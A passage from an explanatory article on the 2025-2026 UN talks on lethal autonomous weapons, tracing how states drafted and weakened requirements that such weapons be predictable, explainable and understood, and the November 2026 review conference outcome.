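Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a spectrum, with no obvious line between predictable and unpredictable weapons. They expect real weapons to fall between the extremes, since no military would want a completely unpredictable one. They would have many parties deliberate to set the limit of tolerable risk. People who live where drones operate are the least likely to be included in that deliberation, and Blanchard and colleagues admit that it is hard to say who should take part.

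A matter of degree can still have a legal limit. The law already forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number, and courts apply it to clear cases. The bigger problem is that a limit for the weapon alone would make little sense, because Trumbull's drone, with the same software, would direct 1 percent of its attacks at buses in one area and half in another. A rule about each use is easier to defend, and the December 2025 draft contained one. That rule would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

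In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep that prohibition. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also calls for two firmer rules, which would reduce how much a commander needs to know. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a drone finds it, whereas a tank remains a military object. This second rule addresses such changes in use, but a drone could still mistake a bus for a tank.

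### What states agreed at the UN talks

The drafting history shows how hard it was to specify who must understand a weapon and what they must understand about it. In February 2025 the campaign group Article 36 (2025) complained that the text did not clearly require users to adequately understand a weapon and its effects. By December the draft said that states should ensure, through tests and training, that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. But according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some delegates noticed that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. The July 2026 draft restored these terms and also included explainability.

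States then argued about how much of each to require. Australia and Singapore asked for a qualifier such as "adequately", and Singapore noted that other delegations kept asking what standard the text required. Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. It proposed that a weapon's behaviour should be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. This wording is more helpful than "explainable" alone, because a tester could at least ask those people questions.

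On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised text. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that a weapon "can be understood". This makes the requirement much weaker, because a state could meet it with a good manual that no commander has read. Chile also regretted that explainability no longer ranked equally with predictability, reliability and traceability, according to the transcript of that afternoon.

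The chair removed another paragraph, which said that states shall refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. The text now includes less about refusing a weapon before it reaches a commander.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a step towards talks on a possible treaty. The chair presented the report the following week and said that its measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained of important deletions and of last-minute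 changes from a few delegations. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Türkiye had already stated that the text creates no new obligations and that each state conducts legal reviews under its existing obligations.

The review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Early on 21 November, the states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty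 was still possible.

The Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. It pointed out that the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had supported negotiating an instrument. The experts now have until 2028. In the meantime, each state decides how well it has to understand a weapon, under the existing laws of war and any rules it has set for its own forces.
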